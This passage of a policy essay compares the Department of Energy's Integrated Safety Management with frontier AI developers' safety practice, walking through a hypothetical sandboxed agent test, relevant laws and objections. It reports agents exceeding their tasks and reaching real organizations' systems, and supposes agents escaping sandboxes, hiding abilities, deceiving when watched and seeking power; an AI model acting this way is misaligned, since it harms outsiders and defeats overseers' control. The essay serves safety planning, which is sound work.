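But OpenAI writes the guidelines and judges the results itself, whereas DOE and a laboratory's operator agree on the conditions together. The company had already held back hazardous work on its own judgment. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment (that a model behaves as its developer intends). Since November, it has also been opening its judgments to some outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including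 METR, that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Agreed standards are among the weakest areas. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, points out that other fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and industry standards, which frontier AI lacks. The entries below compare published practice with ISM's seven principles. Several rest on OpenAI's documents alone, and other developers may do less or publish less.

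| ISM principle | Status | Current practice | What ISM would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line management responsibility for safety | Partly present | At OpenAI, the leader of a frontier training run answers for its safety case | The same rule for tests and internal uses |
| Clear roles and responsibilities | Partly present | All twelve policies have accountability provisions, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who can make or veto the final decision | A named decision-maker for each job |
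| Competence commensurate with responsibilities | Absent as a common requirement | Staff qualifications are not among the nine elements that METR compares | Training and sign-off for the people who run hazardous tests |
| Balanced priorities | Partly present | OpenAI has delayed training and paid for monitoring; several developers judge their risk relative to competitors | Safety objectives and resources that an outside party approves each year |
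| Identification of safety standards and requirements | Absent | Developers mostly write their own thresholds | Standards agreed with an outside authority before work begins |
| Hazard controls tailored to work being performed | Already present | OpenAI adapts safeguards to the model, its environment and the level of risk | A fresh review whenever the task changes |
| Operations authorization | Partly present | OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Conditions that the company does not set alone, with lighter versions for smaller jobs |

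### A test of an AI agent, in five steps

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that models reached real organizations' systems during evaluations. It concludes that agents (models that act through software tools) are a risk across the industry when they are unconstrained. Developers still need such tests, because they must know what an agent can do before they can choose safeguards for it.

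A hypothetical team wants to measure how well an unreleased agent finds and exploits software flaws. It will run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI already takes some of the steps that ISM would require.

*Defining the work* is the job of the researcher who leads the test and is accountable for it. The lead writes down which version of the model will run, which tools it may use, which safeguards the team will relax to see its full ability, how long the run will last and who will watch it. The lead also specifies which changes would make it a new job, such as substituting a newer version of the model or adding a tool. If one of these changes occurs, the team returns to this step. The Los Alamos researcher whose student suffered the eye injury had not recognized that he was starting a new task. An AI researcher could make the same mistake more easily, because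 loading a new model version takes far less effort than rearranging a laser.

The team then *analyzes the hazards*. The agent might leave the sandbox, obtain passwords that work elsewhere in the company, or damage someone else's systems. It might also hide its ability and produce a falsely reassuring result. For each possibility, the team asks how far the harm could spread if the sandbox failed, since July's accident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. ISM's grading would keep this work manageable. With a screening form like Sandia's, the developer could quickly clear a routine test of a weak model and send this one to specialists in security and alignment.

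SLAC's ranking of *controls*, which puts engineered barriers first and human vigilance last, carries over well. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for work that executes model-written code, and it designs its networks so that one breach does not give access to the internet or to other internal systems. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Under ISM, the developer would add limits specific to this test, such as a rule that any attempt to contact an outside system ends the run. A security specialist outside the research chain of command could also reject the plan, as SLAC's laser safety officer can.

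Before the team *performs the work*, someone who did not build the sandbox checks that its barriers hold and that an alarm would reach a person able to act on it. The lead, the responsible manager and the outside specialist then approve this run only. During the run, anyone watching may stop the agent without having to prove that something is wrong. OpenAI's August rules say that staff should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. For a test with relaxed safeguards, pausing first and investigating afterwards would be more cautious, because an agent can do a great deal in half an hour.

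*Feedback* is required even when the test goes smoothly. The lead compares what the agent did with what the analysis predicted and treats a blocked escape as a near miss. The lessons go into the screening form, the sandbox and the plans of other teams that share the infrastructure. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, call for keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, investigating the root causes of serious incidents and publishing the findings. They also call for OpenAI to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Notification matters because a test can harm an outside company that had no part in planning it, much as a container packed at Los Alamos harmed the New Mexico waste repository.

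### What the law already requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that the requirement extends to internal deployment. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer can limit its exposure by making fewer commitments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

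In ISM's terms, California's Senate Bill 53 covers hazard analysis, controls and part of feedback for the company as a whole. It does not require a developer to define each test or authorize it before it starts. DOE's contract clause also begins with a written safety management system, but DOE must approve that system and can order work to stop, powers that the law does not give California.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the trigger is again mainly the model. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.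 That exemption may cover the agent test described above.

AI companies in the United States face no federal equivalent of DOE's clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed that developers file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on how far they have automated their own AI research and how well people oversee it. Developers would have to report material changes within four business days. The disclosures would regularly inform officials about work inside the companies, but the companies would still authorize that work themselves.

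## What would not carry over, and can it be repaired?

DOE designed ISM for hazards that scientists mostly understood, at laboratories that the government owned and paid for. A frontier AI developer has neither advantage, which leads to three serious objections to copying the system. A fourth objection, from DOE's experience, is that staff can learn to complete safety procedures without thinking about the danger.

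### Can anyone list the hazards in advance?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the most important task was to write a specification. He pictured hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

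Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered him in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes does not claim to be an expert in such engineering, but he had worked for several years at a firm where he watched colleagues build missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's corona.

His argument starts with what reliable engineering requires. Engineers must know exactly what a device should do and what conditions it will face, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They must then run tests that produce many measurements, because a mismatch with the predictions may expose a problem nobody had considered.

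Byrnes next imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) told to found and run an innovative company. Jeff Bezos had no specification when he started Amazon in 1994. Nobody could have written one for its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An AGI doing similar work would be valuable because it would find things to do that nobody had thought of, and it would make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check. Engineers could not say what it was supposed to do on a given day, so they could not meet even the first requirement.

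He thinks a list of prohibitions would not solve the problem, because a capable system that followed only the letter would find loopholes. If developers knew how to make it follow the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page list. Gradual testing would not be enough either, because no safe test resembles a world in which millions of AGIs have a real opportunity to take power. He compares such testing to setting off a small nuclear bomb to check whether a bigger one will ignite the atmosphere.

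Byrnes still considers rigorous engineering the only way to get a new system right at the first attempt. Developers would need it because AGIs would have to behave well the first time they had such an opportunity. The specification might have to describe a system's motives instead of its actions, but he does not know how anyone would write or test such a specification. He criticizes the companies, which he thinks lack the ability, the culture, the time and mostly even the desire to do this work.

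Commenters suggested ways around the problem. One proposed making small components highly reliable, as carmakers do without solving every problem of traffic. Byrnes replied that a car might be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter pointed out that engineers can specify the outcomes they want to prevent, and the conditions that allow them, without specifying everything a system does. Someone else suggested limiting things engineers can measure, such as computing power and electricity, and building a simple switch to cut power to the data center.

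Preventing particular outcomes and limiting resources would help ISM more than Byrnes's imagined company, because ISM deals with jobs with boundaries. The team running the agent test described earlier has to know what the agent could reach and keep that small, but it does not have to predict everything the agent will try. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar approach in nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on pressure and temperature instead of monitoring the core in detail.

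Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long assessed safety-critical systems, also explain that the approach is harder to apply to AI because people usually do not know where a general-purpose model will eventually run. This is less of a problem for internal tests, where the developer builds the environment, but it matters more as developers give agents longer assignments and wider access. If an agent's job is to improve the company's training code for a month, for example, a reviewer has no clear boundary to check.

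Hazard analysis is difficult even in mature industries. Bloomfield and Rushby count it among the most failure-prone steps in safety engineering. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to meet the safety requirements. The requirements themselves were flawed, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not accounted for the danger of a single faulty sensor.

A systematic method can identify some hazards that an informal discussion would miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defense. STPA covers failures of control as well as broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them, then maps who or what controls each process, including managers and software. For each control action, such as shutting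 a system down, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody took it, or if someone took it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might occur.

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, which might leak company secrets. He examined one of 18 hazards and developed four unsafe actions into detailed scenarios. The causes in these scenarios included a software bug, a reviewer's misplaced trust, and a security team without enough authority to shut the agent down.

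This was a small demonstration. The sketch was not meant to be complete, so gaps were easy to find, and Mylius did not compare STPA with another method or study a real company's system. He cites a Google pilot that is better evidence that STPA is practical. In that pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in Google's services, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

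STPA still starts from losses and threats that people have thought of. Analysts can use it to find how a control might fail without predicting exactly what a model will do, but it will not reveal an ability that nobody suspects the model has.

When analysts cannot establish how dangerous a job is, managers can still refuse to authorize it. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they cannot guarantee with the required confidence. The engineer roughly estimates that the highest risk industry routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For AI, the essay uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of experts, a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction. These figures are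 not directly comparable, because the first covers a single hazard for a year and the second covers an entire technology. Even so, a developer that strictly applied the rule from mature industries would have to stop much of its frontier work, which is what the engineer recommends.

The second core function, analyzing the hazards, therefore carries over least well. So does the principle of agreeing on safety standards in advance, since nobody can set a standard for a danger they cannot describe. Developers can still define the work, restrict what a system can reach and withhold authorization.

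### A model that behaves better when watched

A laser's hazards do not depend on whether a safety officer is present, but a capable model may behave well when it recognizes a test and differently afterwards. This threatens *feedback and improvement*, the last of ISM's core functions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

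The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire at once, but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. In AI, the obvious response to a failed test can turn an evident failure into a hidden one. If developers train a model until it passes their tests for deception, it may become honest, or it may become better at deceiving them. Under ISM, staff are supposed to find and correct faults, but here the correction could destroy the means of detecting the fault.

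However, much of the feedback that ISM calls for does not depend on the model's honesty. Staff can test barriers and alarms with simulated attacks before they are needed.

Staff can also learn from real incidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests before resuming most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

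A developer can trust bad news of this kind more than good news, such as a year in which no agent tried to escape. Staff should therefore be free to tighten controls after any incident, but should need more than a clean record to relax them. The successive model versions that developers save during training can provide further evidence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that outside evaluators look across these versions for a worrying tendency that rises and then falls sharply. This pattern would be a reason to ask whether training had removed the tendency or only concealed it.

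With those repairs, the *feedback* function still works for the equipment and the people around a model, but much less well for the model itself. Hazard analysis is also less reliable where it depends on the model's behavior in tests. Isolation, limited permissions and the right to stop work remain useful because they do not require trusting the model.

### Nobody outside owns the laboratory

Managers at DOE laboratories also want results, but DOE can cut the operator's fee or order work to stop. At a frontier AI developer, the person leading a training run may be responsible for both its safety and its schedule while rivals prepare competing models, and no outside owner can withhold a contract or a fee.

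One of Mylius's hypothetical scenarios illustrates the conflict. A security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders anyway. This could happen without malice or unusual carelessness.

It would be better to keep the leader of a run accountable and give someone else the power to refuse it. Making the safety department responsible instead would be a poor solution, because the leader knows the work best and would then have even less reason to slow it down.

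Internal reviewers can act fastest and already know the company's systems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in established industries, how independent the checkers must be from the builders depends on how critical the system is. OpenAI's September guidelines give its head of safety, among others, a veto over frontier training runs. That veto is a good defense against one leader's ambition, but a weaker one when the whole company is under pressure, because the reviewers and the leader share an employer.

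Outside auditors, who do not share that employer, have begun to work inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the accident that affected Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised them ongoing access.

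Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be continuously present, as resident inspectors are in American nuclear plants, banks and meat production. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Serious concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company had failed to address them.

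Such evaluators might learn more about daily work than DOE's officials do, but they could not stop it. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also limit what they see. A company that admits evaluators risks bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues mention one possible protection for developers, a clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, but this would defeat much of the purpose of the evaluation.

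Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. An annual audit could expose a policy that staff routinely ignore, but it cannot replace a decision on whether next week's test should go ahead.

A regulator could come closest to DOE's power to halt work against a company's wishes. Britain has expertise in AI safety but has not given any regulator that power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*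 (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The committee also notes that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

Legal power would not be enough without people who understand the work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board worried in 1995 that DOE had too few of them. Rules for AI may also go out of date faster, since AISI says that recent progress has outpaced several risk management practices. Government control does not guarantee independent scrutiny either. DOE wants the research its laboratories produce, and it has recently restricted what the Board can see.

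Liability works without an inspector, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Accidents are already expensive for developers. Charnock and colleagues record OpenAI's statement that its July accident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But courts usually award damages after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. The liability cap that Kierans and colleagues proposed might encourage better procedures, but it would weaken the deterrent against the largest accidents.

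The most convincing substitute for DOE combines internal reviewers who hold a veto, resident evaluators who report what they see, and a regulator with the power to act on those reports. Without the regulator, *operations authorization* is a commitment that only the company can enforce. The lack of an owner like DOE also undermines *line management responsibility* and *balanced priorities*, because the same managers must weigh safety against their own deadlines. A company can still assign clear roles, train its staff properly and carry out all five core functions.

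### Procedures that staff learn to ignore

Raymond Arnold looked for lessons for AI companies in research on high-reliability organizations, which run complex and dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents. The original studies covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. His *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* is a set of rough notes from about ten hours of reading. He thought some habits would transfer, such as tracking failures and resisting oversimplification. He was less sure about letting the person who knows most decide, because the best designers of AI systems may not be the best judges of security.

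Arnold's main doubt was that these organizations get much quicker feedback than AI researchers do. Carrier crews and hospital staff repeat similar tasks, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident soon. In AI research, a skipped check may have no visible consequence for months, or ever, so staff can easily conclude that the check was pointless. Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft or researching dangerous pathogens would be a closer comparison, but he had not found good material on either.

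The most encouraging evidence came from hospitals that had adopted the habits of high-reliability organizations. According to one report, serious safety events had fallen to zero over nine years. Arnold found this hard to believe, partly because the count depended on what the hospitals considered the proper standard of care. When he reviewed his post later, he still suspected the figures were exaggerated, but thought they might indicate the minimum time an organization needs to change its culture. Nine years would be far too slow for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

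Arnold also spent a couple of months trying to understand why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not emphasize high reliability more, but he gradually stopped. Anthropic later published a safety policy that seemed to draw on biosecurity practice. He could not decide whether the policy had real force or was "elaborate Safetywashing".

DOE's experience suggests that an AI developer that copied ISM's forms could produce documents as vague as the one managers approved before the Los Alamos laser injury. Having those documents might reassure executives who would otherwise ask questions.

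The best reply is that ISM scales its rigor to the hazard, so most AI experiments would need only a short screening. Staff would go through the full procedure when a job was plainly dangerous, when they are most likely to see the point of it. Concentrating effort on the dangerous jobs also makes economic sense. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who had worked on large cloud systems said that, beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement requires spending far more money and giving up far more features and speed.

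Grading gives a researcher in a hurry a reason to answer the screening questions in whatever way puts the job in the lowest class. A reviewer from another team could discourage this by checking a random sample of jobs classed as routine against what people actually did. Dangerous jobs need more than a longer checklist. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to provide it.

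AI could reduce the burden of hazard analysis or make the problem worse. Mylius expects that a structured method would let language models do more of the analysis, saving experts' time. But a model can also write a fluent analysis that nobody reads, a modern form of the automated screening that worried the Board's reviewers. A better safeguard is Mylius's advice, drawing on the British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, to keep the analysis focused on action. A developer could apply this by recording how often an analysis leads a team to change or cancel a job. If that almost never happens, either the work is unusually safe or the analysis has become a formality.

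Paperwork most damages *performing work within controls*, because the written limits stop describing what people do. It also harms feedback if staff report only what the forms require. The principle of *tailoring hazard controls to the work* still holds and is the main protection against these problems, provided that the people who do the work help write the controls.
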